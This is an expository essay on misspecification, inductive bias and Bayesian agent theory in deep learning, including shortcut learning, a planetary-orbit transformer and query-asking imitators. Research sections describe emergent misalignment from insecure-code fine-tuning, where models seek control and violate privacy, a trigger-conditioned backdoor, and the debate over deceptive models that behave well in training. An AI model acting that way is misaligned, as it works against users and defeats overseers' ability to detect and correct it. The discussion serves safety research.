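Warstadt and colleagues found that pretraining made their models less likely to rely on a shortcut. Their fully ambiguous tasks are consistent with this rule of thumb, because the combinations of features that separate the two rules never occur in fine-tuning, so the test is out-of-support. The tasks with a few separating sentences are harder to reconcile with it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Tu and others' explanation that pretrained models generalize better from the few examples that contradict a shortcut. If so, pretraining could reduce the number of exceptions a dataset needs, but it would not help if the shortcut improves the best possible predictor in training.

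### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning data can also leave open how widely a behaviour should apply. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on requests unrelated to code, too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the familiar finding that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

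Because the fine-tuning examples contain only code, they do not determine how the model should answer other questions. Both "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests" fit the examples, and training selected something closer to the second rule. Pretraining may have contributed, because a network trained on text about many kinds of malicious behaviour probably already represents the broader rule. A network trained only on code could hardly have learned it.

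A calculation like the earlier one for a large-scale shortcut shows why training might produce the broad rule. Suppose a network has two adjustable weights, both starting at zero. The first acts with strength B and makes every answer more harmful. The second acts with strength 1 and makes only code more harmful. If fine-tuning must raise the harmfulness of code by 1, gradient descent ends at weights of B/(B² + 1) and 1/(B² + 1). The first weight then raises the harmfulness of all other answers by B²/(B² + 1), which is 0.8 when B = 2. Adding ordinary questions with harmless answers to the data would bring the first weight to zero and leave only the narrow rule.

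Changing the context of the training examples can also exclude the broad rule. Betley and colleagues found that the misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A helpful assistant would write such code for a class, so the examples no longer support the hypothesis that the assistant wants to harm the user. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and it misbehaved on other topics only with the trigger. Since the network could make its behaviour depend on context, a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain why it did not restrict the bad behaviour to code.

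*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a different explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment training. It compares the internal representations of a 32-billion-parameter coding model before alignment training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on insecure code. On this account, the model loses a restraint rather than learning a new broad rule. The fine-tuning data still don't specify how to behave on other topics, but the damage to alignment training would cause the misbehavior there, and the strength of the competing rules would matter less.

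*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. Simple erosion does not obviously predict this difference. But the paper describes the cause as unsettled, because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods. It also cites work showing that measured misalignment changes substantially with the judge or the threshold, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its own benchmark therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and also reports the models' capability.

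### Orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied the same question in a setting where the truth is known. They pretrained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. In new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). The researchers then checked whether the transformer used Newtonian mechanics when it learned new tasks.

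In the first test, the transformer was fine-tuned on 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities as the output. A model that reasoned in terms of these quantities should extrapolate similarly for systems in similar states. But the transformer often made different predictions for nearly identical states, and similar predictions for very different ones.

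In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search gave a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found the correct law in every sample when applied to the predictions of a simple method that looked up the two known cases with the most similar true states.

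A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so positions alone might not be enough to work out the force. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also pretrained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formula was still wrong.

It is easy to argue that training failed to select the law, because a network can predict positions very well without computing any force, just as Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses alone. The same researchers found something similar with a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. Pretraining had done little to make it represent anything more. Even so, pretraining helped a transformer judge which colour had more pieces,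 with 96 per cent accuracy compared with 75 per cent for the same architecture without pretraining.

But there is also evidence that the law was out of reach. Fine-tuning included the correct forces for about 9,000 systems, and those data clearly distinguish Newton's law from cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A network that could compute the right quantities should have learned the law from them. (The forces in these systems range over about nine orders of magnitude, so the squared error mostly reflects the largest ones. That may account for some of the failure.)

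*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. After the transformer had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear readout of the vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds, and a network cannot calculate 1/r² accurately without accurate distances. In smaller experiments, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the learned map of positions equally good. Using fewer bins improved the map, while larger vectors hardly helped.

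Liu and colleagues then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training so that the transformers learned to recover from their own errors. These transformers predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they were given. The table shows how well a linear readout recovered the force and the shape of the ellipse.

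| Positions visible | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

A transformer with a context of 100 positions can represent functions that use only the last two. The Newtonian solution was therefore available once the coordinates were usable, but training produced the Keplerian one. The two were not equally good solutions, since the transformers with more context also predicted orbits more accurately. The simplest Newtonian forecast doubles the latest position, subtracts the one before and adds a small correction for gravity. If each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, this forecast has an error of about 0.22, whereas fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages most of the noise away. The training data therefore favoured the Keplerian solution, which makes this partly a structural conflict.

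These results do not fully explain the original failure. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a sun of fixed mass, so two positions were enough to predict the next. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varies, and a model needs at least three positions to infer it. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear readouts, which show that a network contains a quantity but not that the network would use it in a new task. RoBERTa's bias toward surface rules shows that a network can contain information without using it.

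### Telling reach from preference

Pretraining does not change which functions an architecture can express, but it can change which of them fine-tuning reaches with a realistic amount of data. Pretraining therefore reduces misspecification only if the hypothesis class is defined as the functions that training can reach. In a preliminary test, Warstadt and colleagues asked models to recognize sentences that contain a pair of antonyms. Even with unambiguous training examples, only the published RoBERTa could learn to do this.

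Their control tasks separate the two effects well. If a model fails after fine-tuning on unambiguous data, it cannot learn the intended function. If it succeeds there but follows the shortcut on ambiguous data, it prefers the wrong function, and the number of examples distinguishing the two functions needed to change its choice measures the strength of that preference. By this standard, increasing the pretraining data from 1 million to 100 million words mainly made grammatical rules learnable, and the next 30 billion words changed how often the models chose them.

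Comparing a small old model with a large new one cannot separate these effects, because the larger model can express more functions and has usually been trained on more data. Separating them requires varying network size and the amount of pretraining independently, and running the control tasks on every combination. For the orbits, the equivalent control would be to fine-tune on a large set of forces, rescaled so that small ones count as much as large ones. If a transformer with 7,000 bins still failed and one with continuous coordinates succeeded, binning the positions would be the main obstacle. If both succeeded, the original failure would be mostly due to which solution training favored.

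## Which results of agent theory carry over to deep learning agents

Some theorems about agents concern learners whose hypothesis class lacks the true environment, while others concern learners whose class contains it but whose prior and evidence do not identify it. A theorem applies to a deep network only if the network meets its premises, which often cover how the learner updates and acts as well as what its class contains.

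### Predicting as well as the best hypothesis

The bound on a Bayesian's log loss takes two lines to prove. Let h(x) be the probability that hypothesis h gives to the whole sequence of observations x, and let ξ(x) be the average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior π. No term in that average is negative, so for every h

ξ(x) ≥ π(h)·h(x)

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/π(h))

The left side of the second line is the Bayesian's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities given to each observation in turn. The true environment doesn't appear in the proof, so the result doesn't need realizability. MIRI therefore argues that AIXI doesn't have to assume the world is computable. Its predictions come close to those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like.

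A trained network is a single function, so it doesn't meet the premise that a learner predicts with a weighted average of many hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) states that error bounds for a learner that always uses its most probable hypothesis tend to grow with 1/π(h) instead of ln(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Suppose a learner starts with a million equally probable hypotheses, one of them true, and each false one makes its only mistake at a different time. In the worst case, the learner always uses the hypothesis that is about to err, and makes almost a million mistakes. The weighted average has a total log loss of at most about 13.8.

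### Settling on the closest hypothesis

A second result, which goes back to Robert Berk in 1966, applies to a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false. If the data are a random sample from a fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution. The divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true distribution. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for classes with infinitely many parameters.

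For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only a 40 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of heads. The divergences are about 0.020 and 0.087. The difference of 0.067 per flip adds up, so if the odds start even, they typically favour 40 per cent by about 800 to 1 after 100 flips. The theorem does not cover the coin whose runs double in length, because those flips are not a random sample from any fixed distribution.

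The theorem measures distance from the truth on the training distribution, so its guarantee is limited after a shift. A Bayesian who fits straight lines to x² between 0 and 1 will converge to y = x − 1/6, the same line that ordinary fitting returns, so both will predict equally badly between 2 and 3.

Even on the training distribution, the posterior can settle in the wrong place. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) toss a fair coin for each data point. After heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. After tails, both are exactly zero. The learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. The posterior can then miss the right curve, y = 0, even though that curve has substantial prior weight and the points at exactly zero lie on it.

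Bayesian updating overfits. With 100 data points, its average curve wiggles enough to predict badly. In the main experiments, which use independent inputs instead of polynomials, the posterior moves to increasingly complicated models as the data grow. Removing the points at zero makes the noise assumption hold, and the same method then works very well.

The bound on log loss holds throughout. A mixture of wiggly curves that agree near zero but differ elsewhere can represent noise that varies with the input, which no single hypothesis in the class can do. The mixture therefore has lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, although its squared error is much higher. So a guarantee on one measure of error may not limit the error that matters in use.

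Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts for less. At η = 0.4, roughly the value their method chose in the polynomial example, evidence that would favour one hypothesis by 100 to 1 favours it by only about 6 to 1. They say further study is needed to determine whether such failures occur in real-world data. Networks trained on squared error make the same assumption of constant noise but don't compute a posterior, so the experiment gives more reason to be cautious about best-in-class guarantees than to expect the same failure in networks.

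### Small errors that become large in reinforcement learning

An agent's actions affect which data it sees, so an error that is harmless in prediction can be harmful when the agent acts. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), by Simon Du, Sham Kakade and colleagues, proves that the number of trials an agent needs can grow exponentially with its planning horizon, even if its features allow a good approximation of what it is learning. This holds whether the agent learns a model of the environment, the value of each action, or a policy directly.

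In the hard cases, the agent has to search for a rare reward without clues about where it is. Suppose an agent makes 30 choices between left and right, and only one of the roughly one billion final positions carries a reward. Each position can have its own feature vector, nearly orthogonal to all the others, even with far fewer features than positions. A linear function of these features can then predict every reward with a small error. But the agent can't tell from the features which position has the reward, so it has to try about 500 million positions on average. The same agent could learn efficiently from a suitable fixed dataset, so the difficulty lies in finding informative data.

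*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) argues that the exponential lower bound depends on features that are uninformative even though they approximate the rewards well. If a linear model approximates the rewards accurately enough everywhere, the agent can find the rewarding action efficiently. Features learned in pretraining are probably more informative than those in the hard cases, so the bound seems a poor guide to the problems deep agents usually face.

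Amortila and colleagues apply their work on misspecified regression to reinforcement learning from recorded data and from live interaction. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions at random, and the new policy always picks the first. A run of ten first actions is 1,024 times as common under the new policy as in the records. Even if the best function in the class has a squared error of at most 0.0001 everywhere, ordinary fitting can return one with a squared error of about 0.1 under the new policy.

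This is probably the misspecification result that applies most directly to deep agents. Developers train value networks by minimizing squared error, the functions a large network can express plausibly come close to the true function without including it, and an improving policy will visit situations that were rare in its training data. Disagreement-based regression removes the amplification in theory, but developers would have to approximate the method because they cannot compare every pair of functions that a large network can express.

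### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesians argue that an agent whose hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth should also choose its actions differently. They illustrate this with a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and its opponent, chooses which question to ask. The opponent can then bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A bet wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong.

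Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer cannot influence the truth. Each bet then looks worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents, so he accepts. But he has the right answer to both questions only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His real expected result is

0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475

so over 100 rounds he expects to gain $5 but loses $47.50 on average.

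An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions that covers every way Omega might choose the question, and it evaluates each option by its worst case in that set. It refuses to bet because every bet has a negative worst case and refusing is worth zero. If Omega chose questions at random, refusing would cost the agent 5 cents a round.

Bob could also stop losing by considering the hypothesis that he wins against Omega at some fixed but unknown rate. He would soon learn that the rate is about 25 per cent, well below the 48 per cent he needs to break even. He would have to believe in an odd link between his bets and the answers, but this solution suggests that his losses come more from leaving out this hypothesis than from a flaw in all Bayesian reasoning.

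Proponents of infra-Bayesianism see an advantage in hypotheses that can leave parts of the world undescribed. One critic on a forum suspects that the hypotheses would still have to be unfeasibly detailed for the agent to work well. This concern is more pressing because the agent plans for the worst case. If a hypothesis leaves traffic undescribed, for instance, every road might be blocked, so the agent would never set out. Someone might build such an agent, but standard training does not produce a network that holds an explicit set of distributions and plans for the worst of them.

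### Beliefs that the agent never tests

A Bayesian agent may behave badly even if its model class contains the true environment. Its predictions will come to match the environment under the policy it follows, by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, but it may remain wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, but its prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, so it depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language adds at most a constant to the number of prediction errors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that no such bound exists for action, so a bad choice of language can seriously harm the agent's performance.

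The main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built for any computable policy, such as never opening a certain door. It uses an environment ν that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior gives ν weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes their relative weights.

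With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that opening the door would end all reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it expects at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, from opening the door. An agent that expects 0.02 from obeying will so obey, even if the true reward behind the door is 1 and all its predictions about the actions it actually takes are perfect.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which an agent with a finite lifetime considers all policies equally good. The prior is based on a programming language in which every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaging over all such strings makes the expected observations independent of what the agent does. They concede that this language is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement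 Learning* (2016), extends the dogmatic prior to classes of environments that do not contain the Bayesian mixture. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes the agent for departing from a given policy, and gives the copy much more weight.

These priors are deliberately bad, and nobody has shown that gradient descent has one like them. But the mechanism requires only that an agent learn from the results of its own behaviour, as deep agents often do. The CoinRun agent that always found the coin at the end wall received no evidence about the reward for reaching the wall without the coin. Its model class could contain the right value for that reward, but no amount of further training on the same levels would have corrected a wrong one.

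MIRI mentions an optimality result for AIXI with Thompson sampling, a form of exploration in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior. The dogmatic agent would then soon open the door, despite the punishment it expects. But the result concerns long-run performance, and if the punishment is real, the agent gets no second attempt.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

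Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids such experiments by asking the person it is learning to copy. It keeps a probability for each possible model of this demonstrator's policy. At each step it considers only the most probable models, and a parameter α determines how many. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator act. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives both 0.5, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and lets the demonstrator act with probability 0.2.

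The imitator was tested on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The test used about half a million models of her behaviour. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run. No client quit, though each would have done so if the recommendations had clearly departed from their tastes.

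The theorems hold for any computable demonstrator and for environments that never reset, where mistakes can be permanent. If α is well below the prior weight w of the true model, that model very probably stays among those the imitator considers. The probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do falls towards zero. Events that would be extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts, provided the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

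The guaranteed rates are very weak, however. The limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is

|A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. For the travel agent, with equal prior weights, this is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That the imitator needed fewer than 500 queries suggests that the proof is loose, at least for such an easy problem.

An agent can address selection error by asking for the correct answer when its candidate predictors disagree. The two-feature learner would ask at the first input where x₁ and x₂ differ, and the answer would eliminate the wrong predictor. This assumes that the right predictor is among the candidates. Retraining a network with new seeds may not supply it, since ResNet-50 copies often agree on the same wrong answer. An agent comparing those copies would find no disagreement in such cases, so it would not ask.

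### How many questions?

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case where any safe learner has to ask very often. There are N decisions and N equally probable hypotheses about a person, one of which is true. In each decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but in one decision it is the true one, and following any of the others would be catastrophic. The learner cannot tell which decision that is, so it has to ask about all N.

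Kosoy replied with an algorithm whose number of queries depends on the prior probability of malign hypotheses, which predict well until a wrong prediction can do harm. She assumed that every hypothesis predicts one of two actions, 0 or 1, with certainty. The true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, and the learner discards any less probable hypothesis at the start. The malign hypotheses have a total prior probability of at most ε. She also assumed that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, and that making queries never makes it unsafe.

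Let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The learner outputs 0 if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It outputs 1 under the same conditions with 0 and 1 swapped. Otherwise it asks. If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, 0 would still have more weight than 1 after every malign hypothesis was removed, so the output matches that of a safe predictor.

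While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times. After that, a weight of roughly ε remains. Each answer still removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ, which can happen about ε/δ times. The total is of order

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, the bound is roughly 10 + 1,000 queries. In Christiano's case, δ is 1/N and ε is almost 1, so the bound is about N, as it should be.

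Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, he expected something like ε²/δ², which would be a million in the example. His larger worry was that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean at least 10³⁰ queries. If each bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior weight, a malign hypothesis reaches that ratio when its description is only 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis's. He thought this possible, because the true hypothesis has to specify where in the universe the agent's observations come from, and a malign one might do so more briefly.

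Kosoy suggested a prior that would not penalize long descriptions of that location. She was also more optimistic that most flaws in a prior would affect ε and δ alike, while Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw. Michael Cohen argued that early training helps in any case. As long as about half of the competing models mispredict each new observation, the weight of the true model doubles each time, so it can overcome a tiny prior probability. Later, the outcome depends on how the true model compares with the models that deliberately behave well.

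Deep learning adds a further difficulty. Christiano compared training a network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. Running all the plausible ones could multiply the compute needed for each prediction by ε/δ. Kosoy thought practical algorithms could still consider several. One of her ideas was to train a second model to give the opposite prediction and see whether it is harder to train. This would deliberately search for a model that disagrees, instead of relying on a new random seed to produce one.

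### Two meanings of realizability

In 2021, Kosoy and Hubinger debated whether Bayesian guarantees of this kind reveal much about deep learning. Hubinger saw the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference as a main weakness of the guarantees. Kosoy replied that Hubinger's doubts came from the realizability assumption being false, so he should name that assumption as the weakness.

Hubinger could not see how realizability was relevant. He took it to mean that the true model has a nonzero prior probability. This does not help if a deceptive model has a higher prior probability and behaves identically in training, at least when the learner picks the most probable model. He considered such a learner the better description of gradient descent.

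Kosoy then distinguished two meanings of realizability. For worst-case guarantees, it means only that the truth is in the class. For Bayesian guarantees, the bounds depend on how probable the truth is under the prior, so realizability in effect means that one can treat the true environment as drawn from the prior. If the training and deployment environments both come from that prior, they are indistinguishable. Hubinger agreed that the difficulty lies in realizability on this second definition, but seriously questioned whether the assumption applies in practice.

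Suppose the intended model has a prior probability of 0.01, a deceptive one has 0.05, and only these two survive training. Realizability holds in Hubinger's sense, but the learner picks the deceptive model and fails. Realizability in Kosoy's sense treats the world as drawn from the prior, so the deceptive model's predictions would be correct in five out of six worlds with this training data, and choosing it would be a good bet. If it is a bad bet, the prior does not match the world, and realizability in Kosoy's sense does not hold.

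So they agreed about what goes wrong but used different names for it. The intended model is in the class and fits the data, so the failure is a selection error, caused by an inductive bias that favours the other model. Kosoy's query bound also depends on how the prior weights of the two models compare. Here ε/δ is 5, so a learner that could make queries would need only about ten, whereas one that picks the most probable model gets no warning of the error.

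### What follows for each kind of failure

If deep agents fail mainly because the class of functions they can learn lacks a good one, the results on misspecified learners apply to them, with the same limitations. The agent may predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but small errors can grow when its actions change the data it receives, and it may make bad decisions even when its log loss is low.

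If agents fail mainly through selection, a guarantee that an agent is best in class on the training distribution doesn't show whether it will work in deployment. In the two-feature example, every value of a is best in class, including those that fail in deployment. Results about priors, untested beliefs and asking for help are then the useful ones, because they concern how much weight the intended function has compared with the alternatives and which observation would distinguish them.

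Neither set of results helps much with structural conflict. A Bayesian learner trained on the coloured digits would learn to predict the label from colour, and would be right about the environments it had seen. It could do better only if its hypotheses allowed the relation between colour and label to change.

### Learning that stops at deployment

The bound on log loss assumes that the learner keeps updating, but developers usually freeze a network's weights before deployment. Suppose hypothesis A is right and has a prior probability of 0.1, while hypothesis B is wrong and has a prior probability of 0.9. They agree throughout training and always disagree in deployment, and each gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. The table shows how much each learner's total log loss exceeds A's.

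| Learner | After 1 deployment case | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture that continues to update | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixture frozen after training | 2.2 | 2,216 |
| B alone, frozen | 4.6 | 4,595 |

The updating mixture makes one bad prediction and then gives B almost no weight, so its loss never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3. The guarantee therefore limits the loss even from a selection error, as long as updating continues. A frozen mixture has no such limit, because it repeats the same mistake in every case. Updating also requires the learner to find out the right answer after each prediction, which many deployed systems never do. And the limit applies only to log loss, so the first mistake could still be catastrophic.

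A language model with frozen weights can still learn by inferring a task from examples in its prompt. But training determines how well a network does this, and no theorem guarantees that it updates as a Bayesian would.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by never ending training, which they call the obvious downside of their method. If a developer froze the imitator's beliefs but kept its rule for querying the demonstrator, the imitator would still send a query whenever its plausible models made different predictions. It would stay cautious, but it would keep sending queries about the same kind of case because it could not learn from the answers.
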